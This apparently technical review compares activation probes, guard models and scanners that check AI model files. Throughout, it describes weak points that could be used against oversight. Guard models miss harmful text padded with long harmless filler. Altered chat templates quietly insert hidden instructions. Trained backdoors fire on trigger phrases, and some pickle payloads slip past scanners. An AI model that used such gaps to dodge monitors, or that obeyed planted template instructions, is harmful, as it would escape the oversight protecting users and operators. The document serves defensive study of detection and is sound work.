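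Whether the probe or the larger model did better overall depends on how heavily misses are weighted. The team combined the error rates into a weighted average, in which a false positive on ordinary traffic counted 50, a miss 5 and a false positive on a hard negative 2. This gave errors of 2.04% for Flash, 2.21% for Pro, 2.64% for the selected probe and 3.71% for Flash Lite. The paper states that one of its probes outperforms all the language models, but its table contradicts this. In the team's original weighting, a miss counted only 1, and the selected probe came out ahead, at 0.88% against 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash. The team changed the weights because the original ones led to extremely high miss rates. The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language models.

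The team also searched for better probe designs with AlphaEvolve, a Google system that improves programs by having a language model repeatedly rewrite them. After about 2,500 attempts, it produced a probe with an error of 2.53%, not reliably different from the selected probe's. The search used some long prompts to rank candidates, so this probe's success on long inputs is weaker evidence that training on short prompts is enough.

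The best results came from a cascade with two thresholds. A prompt passes as harmless if its probe score is below the lower threshold and is flagged if its score is above the upper one. Flash classifies only the prompts in between. The paper gives their share as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. At around one-fiftieth of Flash's cost, the cascade had a lower test error than Flash alone, which is possible because the probe is sometimes right where Flash is wrong. The evidence for the accuracy gain is weaker than the evidence for the cost saving, because the error bars are wide and mostly overlap.

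In this design, a high probe score is enough on its own to raise a flag, whereas in Anthropic's cascade the classifier's score always contributes. Two flags in the same log can therefore come from different detectors, so the log needs to record which detector produced each flag. The paper does not specify which design Google adopted for the public versions of Gemini or how often that design flags real traffic.

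### Guard models also lose accuracy on long inputs

Dilution affects guard models as well as probes. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) placed short harmful or harmless texts inside Wikipedia passages and ran 13 guard models on the results, two of them at both a strict and a loose setting. When the total length rose from 256 to 32,768 words, the share of harmful texts that the models caught fell by 50 percentage points on average. Llama Guard 4 fell from 55.5% to 7.3%, and Qwen3Guard-Gen at its strict setting fell from 87.9% to 33.5%. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model fell least, from 83.7% to 68.9%.

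To test whether length alone was responsible, Chen and colleagues filled the same number of words with copies of the harmful text. The share caught then fell by 18 points, compared with 51 points when the filler was harmless, so most of the loss comes from the harmless material around the violation. Inside six of the guards, the share of attention on the harmful text dropped by a factor of three to five, and the gap between the logits for "unsafe" and "safe" also narrowed. The attention probe fails in much the same way. One remedy, similar to a sliding window, is to split the input into chunks and judge each one. Adjusting the chunk size to the length of the input, this method improved the six guards' average by 22%.

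*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) reports that adding five harmless retrieved documents to a prompt reversed the judgement of input guards in about 14% of cases. The documents tended to push verdicts towards "safe", which removed some false alarms but also made the guards miss some real violations.

In the test by Chen and colleagues, the guards missed many more harmful texts when inputs were longer, while their accuracy on harmless texts barely changed on average. The number of flags could therefore fall if users started pasting in longer documents, even if their conduct stayed the same. An analyst can check for this if the log records the length of each input.

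### Training a probe to judge an unfinished reply

The Gemini probes classify a complete prompt, but a probe can also monitor a reply as the model writes it. Training a probe to do this is harder because each label applies to a whole exchange. If two replies began with the same harmless paragraph but only one went on to give dangerous instructions, ordinary training would label that paragraph harmful in one case and harmless in the other. This would push the probe's estimated probability of harm towards 50% for harmless text.

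Cunningham and colleagues changed the training in two ways. They averaged the logits over a sliding window of 16 tokens, so that a single stray token could not decide the outcome. They also gave each position t in the text its own weight in the training penalty:

weight of t = e^(z_t) / (sum of e^(z) over all positions)

If three positions in a harmful exchange have smoothed logits of −3, −3 and 2, the first two get weights of less than 1% each and the third gets nearly 99%. The probe therefore incurs almost no penalty for low scores on the harmless opening, provided that it gives a high score once the harm appears. In a harmless exchange with the same logits, the 2 would be a false alarm and would account for nearly all the penalty. This weighting suits a system in which one high score is enough to stop the reply.

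At run time the probe replaces the window with an exponential moving average, so it stores one number instead of the last 16 scores. The team evaluated it on about 7,000 exchanges from attackers whose work was not used in training. Each change to the training lowered the share of attacks that succeeded, and both together lowered it most. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens did worse.

This linear probe reads every layer of Claude Sonnet 4. It let about 1.4% of attacks succeed, and versions that read fewer layers did worse. Kramár and colleagues did not test probes that read every layer, so it is unclear whether Google's designs would also improve with the extra layers.

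The team set the probe and two separate classifiers to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, then compared them. The probe did better than the smaller classifier and almost as well as the larger one, which the team had fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often, though the paper does not give the rate. The team cut every exchange off at 20,000 tokens, so the comparison did not cover very long inputs.

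### Do probes and guard models make the same mistakes?

Combining two detectors helps most when they fail on different items. If each misses 10% of attacks and the misses are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both. If they always miss the same attacks, the second detector catches nothing that the first one misses.

Cunningham and colleagues measured how similarly pairs of detectors ranked the attack exchanges from least to most harmful. The probe and the larger classifier agreed less than the two separate classifiers did. The team concludes that the probe draws on signals that complement those of a separate classifier. The evidence is somewhat indirect because it concerns how the detectors ranked attacks, not which attacks each one missed, and lower agreement does not establish that the detectors are independent.

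Averaging the logits of the probe and the larger classifier let fewer attacks succeed than using either alone. It also worked better than averaging the two classifiers, which takes more compute. The team chose the weights for each average on the same exchanges it used for the test, which usually makes results look better than they are, but equal weights did almost as well. A reviewer therefore has somewhat better evidence of a violation when a probe and a guard model both flag an exchange than when two similar guard models do.

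### Does a probe need the original computation?

One explanation for these results is that activations contain information that the text does not. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit From Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this idea by examining whether a monitor needs the activations from the run that produced the model's behaviour, or whether activations from a later run on similar text would be enough.

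In the main task, four open models read a personal anecdote and judged whether its author was in the wrong. The prompt included a hint about which answer the user preferred. A monitor then had to detect whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. In a second task, two of the models reviewed proposed code changes that contained an injected instruction to accept them.

The researchers trained some monitors on the original activations and others on activations from the same model reading an altered version of the conversation. The altered version paraphrased the conversation, changed its chat format, or kept the original wording and added a system prompt explaining that it was a replay.

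The study measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a monitor scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Monitors with the original activations scored between 0.96 and 0.98 on the anecdotes, and across both tasks they beat the best alternative by at most 0.014. Paraphrasing had a larger effect and lowered AUROC on the anecdotes by between 0.07 and 0.10. The original activations also helped more on examples where rewording the prompt changed whether the hint made a difference.

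For behaviour like this, a monitor can recover most of what it needs by running the same text through the same model again. The study does not show whether a probe has information that a guard model lacks, because every monitor in it still read the target model's own activations. The monitors were also more complex than linear probes, consisting of small sets of extra weights that switch on inside the model after the conversation ends. None of the tasks involved recognising a harmful request, where most of the evidence is presumably in the text already. The best-supported reason to use a probe is still that it takes little compute, and the second is that its pattern of errors is different.

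The result by Oldfield and colleagues helps anyone who wants to re-examine old traffic. Activations are too large to keep, since at two bytes per number the 46-layer model above would produce about 7.5 gigabytes for one exchange of 20,000 tokens. But an operator that has kept the exact text and the model can run the text again and apply a newer probe.

### Access, retraining and repeatability

Only whoever runs a model can read its activations, so a company that buys access to a closed model cannot build its own probe, though it can use the provider's flags. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can build one if it has suitable labelled examples. The probe returns a number without a reason, so a reviewer still has to work out which rule the text might break.

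A probe is also trained on the activations of one version of one model, and further training of the model can change what those activations represent. Cunningham and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 for their experiments, but the production system guards Sonnet 4.5 and its probe reads that model's activations. A guard model that reads text can keep working when the guarded model changes, although its accuracy may shift if the replies look different. None of these studies measured how quickly a probe's accuracy falls after an update, so retraining the probe and resetting its threshold for each new version of the model is the cautious choice.

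Smaller technical changes affect probes less. Servers process several requests at once, and the number in each batch slightly alters how the hardware rounds its arithmetic. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, trained 768 probes on three open models to detect spam and classify the sentiment of film reviews, then varied the batch size and numerical precision. On prompts, 0.076% of the probes' classifications changed.

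When the probes read text that the model had generated, 2.8% of their verdicts changed, mainly because rounding had led the model to choose different words. At most 0.15% of verdicts changed where the token at the probed position was the same in both runs, compared with 12.9% where it differed. Much of this did not show in overall accuracy, because changes in opposite directions cancelled out. An investigator checking an old flag should therefore run the probe on the stored reply, because regenerating the reply may produce different text and a different verdict.

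## What can be learned from a model file without running it?

An operator can run a static scan on a model's files before there is anything for a guard model or probe to check. The scan can establish quite firmly whether a file is the approved one, and often whether loading it would run unexpected code. It reveals much less about how the model will behave.

### The parts of a deployed model

A model arrives as a folder of files, or as one file that bundles several parts.

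| Part | What it holds | Can it carry a program? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | the numbers learned in training | in some formats, such as pickle |
| Configuration | settings for the architecture | in some formats, by naming code to load |
| Tokeniser | the vocabulary for splitting text into tokens | sometimes, as an accompanying Python file |
| Chat template | rules for turning a conversation into the text the model reads | yes, a small one that writes text |
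| Adapter | a small set of extra weights that modifies the model | in some formats |
| Loading code | Python files that build the model | yes, by design |

An altered part of a model file can change the model's answers instead of attacking the computer that loads the file. For example, someone can train the weights so that the model gives false answers whenever a certain phrase appears. Most scanners check only for attacks on the computer.

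### Why loading a file can run a program

To save a model, software turns an object in memory into a sequence of bytes, which programmers call serialisation. Python's own format for this, pickle, stores instructions for rebuilding the object, and Python carries them out when someone loads the file. Many instructions just create numbers or lists, but others import a function by name and call it, because some objects need a function to rebuild them. Pickle doesn't restrict which functions a file may call, so a malicious file can call one that runs operating-system commands and may do damage before anyone sends the model a prompt.

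SafeTensors, a format that the model-sharing platform Hugging Face released in 2022, stores only weight values, so there are no instructions to carry out. Pickle is still common. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found pickle files in 44.9% of popular Hugging Face repositories in March 2025. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. Newer projects seem to prefer safer formats, but the later study left out older repositories that people still download, so the two figures don't show that pickle use fell by four-fifths. Publishers also often keep a pickle copy beside the SafeTensors one, so a ban on pickle has to cover the file that the software loads.

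SafeTensors files don't define the model's architecture. The definition usually comes from a well-known library, but sometimes from Python code in the same repository as the weights.

Other formats store the architecture too, and they can be unsafe even if they avoid pickle. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) examined two libraries, Keras and Skops, that describe a model in JSON, a plain data format. The loading software turns this description into Python objects, and weak checks at that step can let a malicious file run code. The paper reports six previously unknown vulnerabilities, some in this step and others in how the libraries handled older formats. Each let a file run any code its author chose, and the maintainers have since fixed all six.

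Keras has a setting called "safe mode". In the team's survey, 53 practitioners rated their comfort with loading a shared model at 7.8 out of 10 with the setting on and 4.5 with it off. Google's security team told the researchers that it does not consider the setting reliable enough to be a security boundary.

### Comparing a file with an approved copy

The simplest check compares file digests without interpreting the files' contents. When a company approves a model, it computes a digest of every file and keeps the digests in a list. Before each load, software computes them again and flags any file whose digest is not on the list. This catches changes made in the publisher's repository, during the download or in the company's own storage. It cannot distinguish an attack from a harmless update, and it will pass a file that was already malicious when the company approved it.

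A signature adds evidence about where the file came from. The publisher signs the digest with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify that the private key's holder signed exactly those bytes. A signed file may still be harmful, because the publisher may be malicious or careless, or may have lost control of the private key.

Both checks need a trusted reference, which many downloads lack. Developers usually release full-precision weights, and other people convert them into smaller files in GGUF, a format that packs the weights, tokeniser and chat template together. The converted file has a different digest from anything the developer released. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, counted over 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026 and report that people redistribute them without signatures or build records.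 A company can still approve one converted file and check its digest from then on, but it has to trust whoever converted the file.

### Denylists and allowlists

An operator who has no approved copy has to look inside the file. A pickle scanner lists the functions that the file would import, without running it, and checks each one against a list. ModelScan flags any file that imports a function on its denylist of dangerous functions. PyTorch, the main library for building models, has a loader that uses a fixed allowlist of safe functions and refuses any file that needs anything else.

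PickleBall (Kellas et al.) makes a separate allowlist for each library. It starts from the library's source code and the class of model that the user expects to load. It adds that class to the list, then the types of all its attributes, and repeats this for each new type until it finds no more. A second, much shorter list holds the functions that the file may call as well as import. The analysis takes a median of 14 seconds per library.

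When a file refers to something that is not on the list, PickleBall substitutes an inert placeholder and raises an error only if the program tries to use it. This lets many harmless files load even though they contain unneeded information left over from training.

Kellas and colleagues tested the methods on 252 harmless models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious files, two of which they had built themselves.

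| Method | Malicious files missed, of 84 | Harmless models flagged or refused, of 252 |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan (denylist) | 9 | 16 |
| PyTorch's loader (fixed allowlist) | 0 | 95 |
| PickleBall (allowlist for each library) | 0 | 51 |

Five of ModelScan's misses used functions that were not on its list, and the other four had malicious content that the scanner never reached. (The paper states in one sentence that ModelScan had no false positives, but its table shows some.) A denylist can always be missing something, because whoever writes it has to think of every dangerous function in advance. The allowlists stopped every attack. They could still fail if someone found a harmful way to combine permitted functions, though Kellas and colleagues know of no such attack.

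The refusals came from very few libraries. All 95 of the PyTorch loader's refusals involved four of the 16 libraries. PickleBall refused 51 models, and 44 of them were versions of YOLO, a family of image-recognition models. It refused these mainly because the function names in their files are inconsistent. Excluding YOLO, PickleBall refused 7 of 189 harmless models, or 3.7%, compared with 20.2% overall. A company can therefore predict its own false alarms better from the libraries it uses than from the overall rate.

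### Judging how a file uses a function

Many functions have both harmless and harmful uses. For example, ordinary YOLO files use a function that fetches part of an object by name, but an attack could use it too. A scanner that checks only function names cannot distinguish these uses. DITTO examines how the file uses the function.

It first uses the normal loading software to find the pickle instructions, so that it reads the same content a real load would. It then simulates the instructions, replacing each risky import or call with a placeholder and recording what would have happened. Next it discards routine steps from the record, which shortens the average record from about 255,000 tokens to 28,000. Finally, a language model uses the remaining steps to assess whether the file is only rebuilding a model, and explains the result.

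Qin and colleagues tested DITTO and three other scanners on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. About a third came from the PickleBall collection, including one that Kellas and colleagues had counted as malicious but Qin and colleagues found to be harmless.

| Scanner | Files scanned, of 1,051 | False positive rate | Miss rate | Malicious files not scanned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 833 | 4.9% | 8.4% | 9 |
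| PickleScan | 1,033 | 28.7% | 0% | 8 |
| Fickling | 1,039 | 99.5% | 1.2% | 9 |
| DITTO | 1,051 | 0.7% | 0% | 0 |

The published error rates cover only the files each tool managed to scan. The last column is calculated from those rates and the published F1 scores. If unscanned files count as misses, ModelScan missed 16 of the 92 malicious files, or 17%, and PickleScan missed 8 instead of none. A log should therefore have a separate entry for "not scanned". Fickling flagged nearly everything because its default allowlist contains only a few of Python's built-in functions.

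DITTO's results depend heavily on which language model does the judging. The default, a DeepSeek model, missed nothing but raised seven false alarms on average. GPT-4.1-nano raised three but missed 24 malicious files, all demonstrations that did no real damage. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made no errors. The default judge raised 20 false alarms across three runs, and in seven of those 20 its verdict contradicted its reasoning. The judge's input also includes text written by the file's author, who could use it to try to influence the verdict. Qin and colleagues report only a preliminary test of this, in which the judge still detected the attack.

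DITTO takes about 4.2 seconds per file, while the other scanners take about 0.2 seconds. The extra time hardly matters, because a company scans a file once and may then use it for months.

### What a "Safe" label on a hub means

Hugging Face runs several scanners on uploaded files and shows the most severe result as the file's label. With the platform's permission, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded seven malicious files and four harmless ones, several weeks after the vulnerabilities they had found became public.

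| | Labelled "Unsafe" | Labelled "Safe" | No label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Harmless | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Both malicious files with a "Safe" label were in the Skops format, which none of the scanners supported. One scanner returned "No issue" and another "not a model", and the platform converted these results into "Safe". The two false alarms were Keras models that two scanners flagged merely for containing a custom function, though the function was harmless. Eleven files chosen to test weak points cannot give error rates for ordinary uploads, but they show that "Safe" may mean no scanner supported the file's format.

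Qin and colleagues studied 8,859 pickle files from popular recent repositories, of which Hugging Face labelled 5,840 safe, 2,998 "caution" and 21 unsafe. They inspected all 21 unsafe files and found no malicious behaviour, so the "unsafe" label had zero precision in this sample. Popular repositories probably contain very few malicious files, so the label's precision may well be higher in obscure repositories.

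### Repositories that ship their own code

Some models have an architecture that no standard library supports, so the publisher includes Python code to build it. This code normally runs only if the user turns on a setting, and it then has the same access to the computer as any other program the user starts. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found such code in 36,697 of 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories (1.74%), and another 9,400 on four other hubs.

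The team identified the code that could run during loading and examined it with general-purpose checkers. Bandit, which looks for insecure code, flagged 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories that contain custom code, but 78% of its findings were the same low-severity warning about a common debugging statement. YARA, which searches for known malware patterns, matched something in 7% of the repositories, and 83% of those matches were for a 3D graphics file format. These counts reflect programming style and file types more than malicious intent.

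Siddiq and colleagues also ran four scanners of the kind that hubs use on model files, including PickleScan and ModelScan. None found anything in the code that runs when a model is loaded. These tools mainly examine saved model objects, so a clean result is weak evidence that the Python files in the same repository are safe. As of October 2025, Hugging Face was the only one of the five hubs with documented automatic scanning, and none of the five isolated custom code while it ran.

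A company can enforce a ban on unreviewed code shipped with a model more easily than a ban on malicious code. Software can detect an unexpected Python file with certainty, but deciding whether its code is malicious takes a human reader or a much better tool.

### Altered chat templates

On every request, a chat template combines the system prompt, the user's messages and any earlier replies into the text given to the model. Fogel and colleagues showed that an altered template can add hidden instructions to this text when a condition is met, without any change to the weights. When they uploaded models with altered templates to Hugging Face, the platform's scan did not flag them, because it checks for malware and unsafe loading, and the templates involve neither. Limiting what a template may do on the computer doesn't prevent this either, since the harm comes from the text the template produces.

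A line-by-line comparison with the developer's official template would reveal the addition. Fogel and colleagues released a tool for this, but they warn that it would raise too many false alarms across a hub, because organisations often edit templates for legitimate reasons. The check looks more practical inside one company, which can approve its own edited templates and store a digest of each separately from the rest of the file. Even a hub might be able to review the templates, since the 1.8 million GGUF files contained only 3,130 distinct ones.

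Detection is harder without a reference copy. Fogel and colleagues propose scanning for combinations of features that legitimate templates rarely have. They say this would have caught both altered files in their evaluation, but a careful attacker could disguise the pattern, and they leave open whether the method would work at the scale of a hub. *BadTemplate* (2026) reports that a general language model asked to read templates missed the vast majority of altered ones.

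An altered template also affects prompt inspection, because a detector that checks only the user's message misses the text the template adds afterwards. An operator can fix this by inspecting and logging the final text that goes into the model.

### Weights trained to misbehave

A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A backdoor trained into the weights adds no suspicious function to the file, and the file will still have a valid signature if the publisher signed it. To find one, a static scan can only look for statistical traces of the training.

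One method compares the file's weights with those of the original model. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an altered copy of the small model Phi-2 in which this comparison showed a large outlier. A spectral check, which looks for unusual structure in a block of weights, flagged only one of the two altered blocks. Ordinary fine-tuning also changes weights, so a difference alone does not indicate tampering.

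In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) ranked every token in the vocabulary by a statistic computed from the weights alone. For all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small language models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. In eight models with backdoors trained to avoid the method, the trigger still ranked first in some part of the weights, but other tokens scored higher overall. A clean model also has a top-ranked token, so an operator would need a threshold to decide which models to flag.

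Adapters are a natural target for scanning because they are small and widely shared. *TokenScanner* (2026) tests the whole vocabulary against adapters for image generators. It detected 96.55% of adapters with backdoors, and 80% for the hardest type of attack, with a false positive rate of 10.95%. If one adapter in a thousand had a backdoor, this scanner would raise about 110 false alarms for each backdoor it found. It could help a team choose which adapters to test further, but refusing everything it flagged would block many harmless ones. *LoRAScan* (2026), tested on 75 adapters for language models, instead looks for trigger prompts in the activations while the model runs, so it can flag a trigger only when somebody uses it.

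No published scan can yet certify that a set of weights has no backdoor. A clean result is weak evidence that there is none, particularly when the model is large or the attacker knows the detection method.

### Which results to record

Four results from file checks count as policy violations without further interpretation, if the company has written a rule for each one.

| Result | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
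|---|---|---|
| Unapproved digest | the file differs from every approved one | whether the difference is harmful |
| Failed signature | the expected key did not sign these exact bytes | whether the cause was an attack or a mistake |
| Forbidden format | the file type can run code on loading | whether this file does so |
| Unexpected code | the model comes with code that nobody approved | what the code does |

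If the rule is "load only approved files", every unapproved digest is a real violation, even when the cause is a routine update. A count of these violations measures how well staff follow the rule, and it could rise sharply in a month with no attacks. Unlike an unapproved digest, a scanner's verdict that a file is malicious still needs someone to check it.

An entry for such a verdict needs to include the scanner's version, as with any other detector, because an unchanged file that passed before a rule update might fail after it. For example, Hugging Face announced new detection rules from one of its scanning partners after a Keras vulnerability became public.

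## What does running a model under observation add?

A behavioural scan loads a file on an isolated machine and records what the file does, which a static scan can only predict. On public model hubs, behavioural scans have so far helped more by clearing false alarms than by finding attacks that static scanners missed. Their main weakness is that they miss any attack that does not start during the test.

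### System calls

A program must go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file or use the network. Each request to the kernel is a system call. On Linux, openat opens a file, read copies data from it, connect opens a connection to another computer, sendto sends data and execve starts another program.

Malicious code in a model file has to make system calls to steal data or take over the machine, so a scanner that monitors these calls can detect an attack however the attacker has hidden the code. It cannot detect a model trained to give false answers, because such a model makes the same calls as an ordinary one.

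Loading one model can produce thousands of system calls. Most come from the framework (the library that loads and runs the model), the graphics drivers and other supporting software, so the scanner has to separate the model's own calls from the rest.

### How MODELSHIELD reaches a verdict

MODELSHIELD, the scanner in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, reaches a verdict on a model file in six steps.

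1. It identifies the file's format. It checks the configuration and the file extension against 36 supported formats, and it reads the file's first bytes if an extension such as .bin could mean several things.
2. It generates an input. The configuration usually shows whether the model expects text, images, sound or a table, and MODELSHIELD makes up data of that kind.
3. It wraps the framework's loading and inference functions in its own code (inference means running the model to get an output). When one of these functions starts, the wrapper writes an identifier and the current phase, loading or inference, into a table that the kernel can read.
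4. It records system calls inside the kernel with eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, pre-checked programs whenever a chosen event occurs. The record includes the file path or network address that a call refers to.
5. It attributes each call to a model operation by looking up the thread that made the call in the table from step 3. New threads and programs inherit the identifier, so MODELSHIELD can trace a command back to the loading function even through several intermediate programs.
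6. It compares the calls from each phase, in order, with 195 patterns in eight classes. The largest class has 83 patterns and covers theft of sensitive information. Others cover remote control, ransomware and cryptocurrency mining.

If step 5 finds no identifier, MODELSHIELD checks several other records and, as a last resort, attributes the call to the model it is testing. This is reasonable in a sandbox that tests one model at a time but would not work on a server that runs several at once.

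### Why one suspicious call is not enough

One pattern for credential theft has four steps. The program opens a credential file, such as a user's private key for logging in to other machines. It then reads from the file, connects to an outside address and sends data over the connection.

Harmless software makes similar calls. A model might read the machine's list of host names to look up an address, then connect to a server to download its weights. A scanner that flags every file read or connection would flag this too, and one that checks only the order of the calls might misclassify it as theft.

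MODELSHIELD therefore also requires the steps to be linked. The program must read from the file it just opened and send data over the connection it just made. Some patterns also compare the number of bytes. If a program reads a 3,000-byte key and then sends about 4,000 bytes, the amounts match, because a common way of encoding data as text makes it a third longer. A 200-byte download request would be too small to match.

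The paper states that MODELSHIELD flags access to a sensitive file only if a harmful step follows, but one of its patterns covers simply opening and reading a credential file during inference. This exception is sensible, since a model does not need credentials to answer a prompt. But it means a reviewer has to check which pattern raised a flag before concluding that data left the machine.

### Results on a shared test collection

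The MODELSHIELD team tested several scanners on the 252 harmless and 84 malicious files that Kellas and colleagues assembled for PickleBall. ModelAudit is another static scanner.

| Tool | Harmless files flagged or refused | False positive rate | Malicious files missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MODELSHIELD | 0 | 0% | 37 | 44.0% |
| PickleScan | 16 | 6.3% | 5 | 6.0% |
| ModelScan | 16 | 6.3% | 9 | 10.7% |
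| ModelAudit | 91 | 36.1% | 2 | 2.4% |
| PickleBall | 51 | 20.2% | 0 | 0% |

MODELSHIELD raised no false alarms in 252 files. A reasonable upper bound on its true false-alarm rate is 1.2%, because at that rate a random sample of this size would still contain no false alarms about 5% of the time. MODELSHIELD also missed far more malicious files than any other tool in the table.

| Why MODELSHIELD missed the file | Files |
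|---|---|
| The payload ran but did nothing that MODELSHIELD counts as harmful | 23 |
| The payload needed software that the test environment lacked | 5 |
| The payload was for Windows | 4 |
| The payload failed because of an error or a missing file | 4 |
| The collection had mislabelled a harmless file as malicious | 1 |

After the team installed the missing software, MODELSHIELD detected all five files in the second row, which reduced the miss rate to 38%. The team points out that MODELSHIELD flagged every malicious pattern it observed. The remaining misses therefore don't show a fault in the pattern matching, but a company that relied on the scan would still have loaded a file whose payload could work on another machine.

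### Is a harmless demonstration a violation?

Of the 23 payloads that ran without being flagged, 16 only printed a message and four wrote files in unimportant places. Whether these are violations depends on the company's rule. A file that only prints a message violates a rule against loading files that run unapproved code, but not a rule against loading files that harm the computer.

Flagging every file that runs unapproved code is better for deciding what to load, because anyone who can make a file print a greeting can make the next version do something worse. Flagging only files that do something harmful is better for counting attacks, because it leaves out harmless demonstrations. A log can support both uses if it records "ran unapproved code" and "did something harmful" in separate fields.

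MODELSHIELD's definition falls between the two rules. One model that the paper lists as malicious only runs a standard command that creates an empty file or updates a file's date. The patterns initially classified this model as harmless. GPT-5.5 found it while reviewing the call records of 10,000 models classified that way, and the team then added a pattern for it.

In *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026) measured how much the definition matters. They tested RE-MOAT, their own behavioural scanner, on nearly the same collection. With the original labels, it missed 21 of 80 malicious files, or 26%. The team argued that these 21 could not harm a computer and relabelled them as harmless. With no change to either tool, the relabelling reduced RE-MOAT's misses to 0 of 59 and raised PickleBall's false positive rate from 20.5%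 to 26.5%, because PickleBall had refused all 21 files.

These comparisons also depend on how each team runs the tools. The MODELSHIELD paper reports that Fickling missed 82 of the 84 malicious files, whereas Digregorio and colleagues found that it missed none. The most likely explanation is that the teams used different functions of the program or counted its crashes differently.

### What the scan of public models found

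MODELSHIELD's public scan covered 145,000 models uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026. All 41 malicious models were among the 105,000 from Hugging Face, and the team calls two of them real-world malware. The first was presented as a language model that needs about 300 megabytes of weights, but its file was 10.2 kilobytes and connected a command line on the victim's machine to an outside server. It had 108 downloads in three days, and none of the platform's scanners had flagged it. The second looked like an adapter but collected system details and the list of user accounts, then sent them to outside servers.

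Most of the others look like demonstrations. At least 31 of the 41 repositories have "bypass" or "poc" (proof of concept) in their names. Two accounts uploaded 15 of them, and only six had any recorded downloads. All 41 could run their authors' code, but reporting them as "41 attacks" would exaggerate what the scan found.

Malicious models are so rare that even a fairly low false positive rate produces mostly false alarms. A scanner with a 6% false positive rate, close to PickleScan's on the test files, would raise about 8,700 false alarms on 145,000 models. Even if it caught all 41 malicious ones, fewer than one flag in 200 would be correct. At the 1.2% upper bound on its false positive rate, MODELSHIELD would raise about 1,700 false alarms. The paper does not report how many of MODELSHIELD's flags the team rejected during this scan, so its precision on public models is unknown.

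These projections depend on the 252 harmless test files being similar to the models on a hub. The files probably are not, because they come from so few libraries. ModelAudit alone flagged 36% of the test files, but when the team ran ModelScan, PickleScan, Fickling and ModelAudit on 10,000 of the public models, the four tools together flagged only 565, or 5.7%.

Manual inspection found that eight of those 565 models were malicious and 557 were false alarms. MODELSHIELD detected five of the eight. Two of the three it missed crashed the framework before their payloads ran, and the third read a sensitive file but did nothing harmful with it. With only eight malicious models, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 76%.

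In the paper's own table, Fickling flagged all 19 malicious models in plain pickle format and ModelAudit flagged all 22 in other formats, so together they flagged all 41. This contradicts the paper's claim that MODELSHIELD found models no other scanner detected. MODELSHIELD's contribution on these models was better evidence that the flags were right, because it recorded what each payload did.

MODELSHIELD detected all 29 published test cases designed to get past static scanners. For nine of them, the static scanners either raised no flag or raised the same flag on harmless models. The team had given 25 of the 29 the same payload, which reads a login key and which MODELSHIELD's patterns already cover. The result is therefore good evidence that hiding a payload in the file does not help much against a behavioural scan, but it shows little about unfamiliar kinds of harm.

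MODELSHIELD took an average of 17.8 seconds per model, so one installation can scan about 4,900 models a day. Scanning all 10,000 models in the subset would take about 49 hours, while scanning only the 565 that static tools flagged would take less than three hours. However, a hub that scanned only the flagged models would miss any attack that the static tools miss.

### How common are malicious models?

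Three teams have published counts for Hugging Face. *Models Are Codes* (2024) reports the earliest count, which comes from a static scanner called MalHug. The MODELSHIELD team later extended its scan to 19 August 2026.

| Scan | Models or files | Malicious | Roughly one in |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Models Are Codes* | more than 705,000 | 91 | 7,700 |
| Digregorio and colleagues, repositories last updated in 2025 | 77,974 | 23 | 3,400 |
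| MODELSHIELD, March to May 2026 | 105,000 | 41 | 2,600 |
| MODELSHIELD, extended scan | 224,164 | 105 | 2,100 |

The rate seems to rise over time, but the table does not establish a trend because the teams used different scanners, selected models differently and defined "malicious" differently. The difference in definitions matters most. Across its two scans, the MODELSHIELD team identified only four cases of what it calls real-world malware among about 329,000 Hugging Face models, or about one in 82,000.

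### Other ways to judge behaviour

MODELSHIELD looks for known harmful sequences, while DynaHug, the scanner presented in *Malicious ML Model Detection by Learning Dynamic Behaviors* (Nambiar, Pradhan and Soremekun, 2026), learns what harmless models do. DynaHug loads a PyTorch model in an isolated container and counts how often each system call occurs. A classifier trained on the counts from about 2,000 popular models for the same task, such as text generation, then flags the model if its counts look unusual.

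In the developers' tests, DynaHug flagged 1 of 2,025 harmless text-generation models and 28 of 2,004 harmless text classifiers. It missed less than 1% of the malicious files for each task. Nearly all of those malicious files were originally harmless models into which the developers had inserted a payload. Among models that convert text into numerical features, DynaHug caught only 13 of the 17 malicious files that came from real repositories.

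In the MODELSHIELD team's test, however, DynaHug flagged all 336 files in the PickleBall collection, harmless and malicious alike. The team attributes this to its use of a classifier trained on text-generation models, while the collection covers many tasks. That may not fully explain the result, because in a second test DynaHug gave every file the same score, including a harmless PyTorch model. Nambiar and colleagues warn that call records vary with software environment and hardware, so a classifier trained on one machine may flag everything as unusual on another. A company would probably have to retrain DynaHug on its own machines and test it there. Its flags would also be harder to review than MODELSHIELD's, because an unusual number of calls does not show what the model did.

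RE-MOAT uses an allowlist of actions. Its developers ran about 1,600 models, recorded what each framework did while loading or running them, and checked every new action by hand. The resulting list has only 27 distinct entries. Adding a new framework takes an experienced analyst one or two working days.

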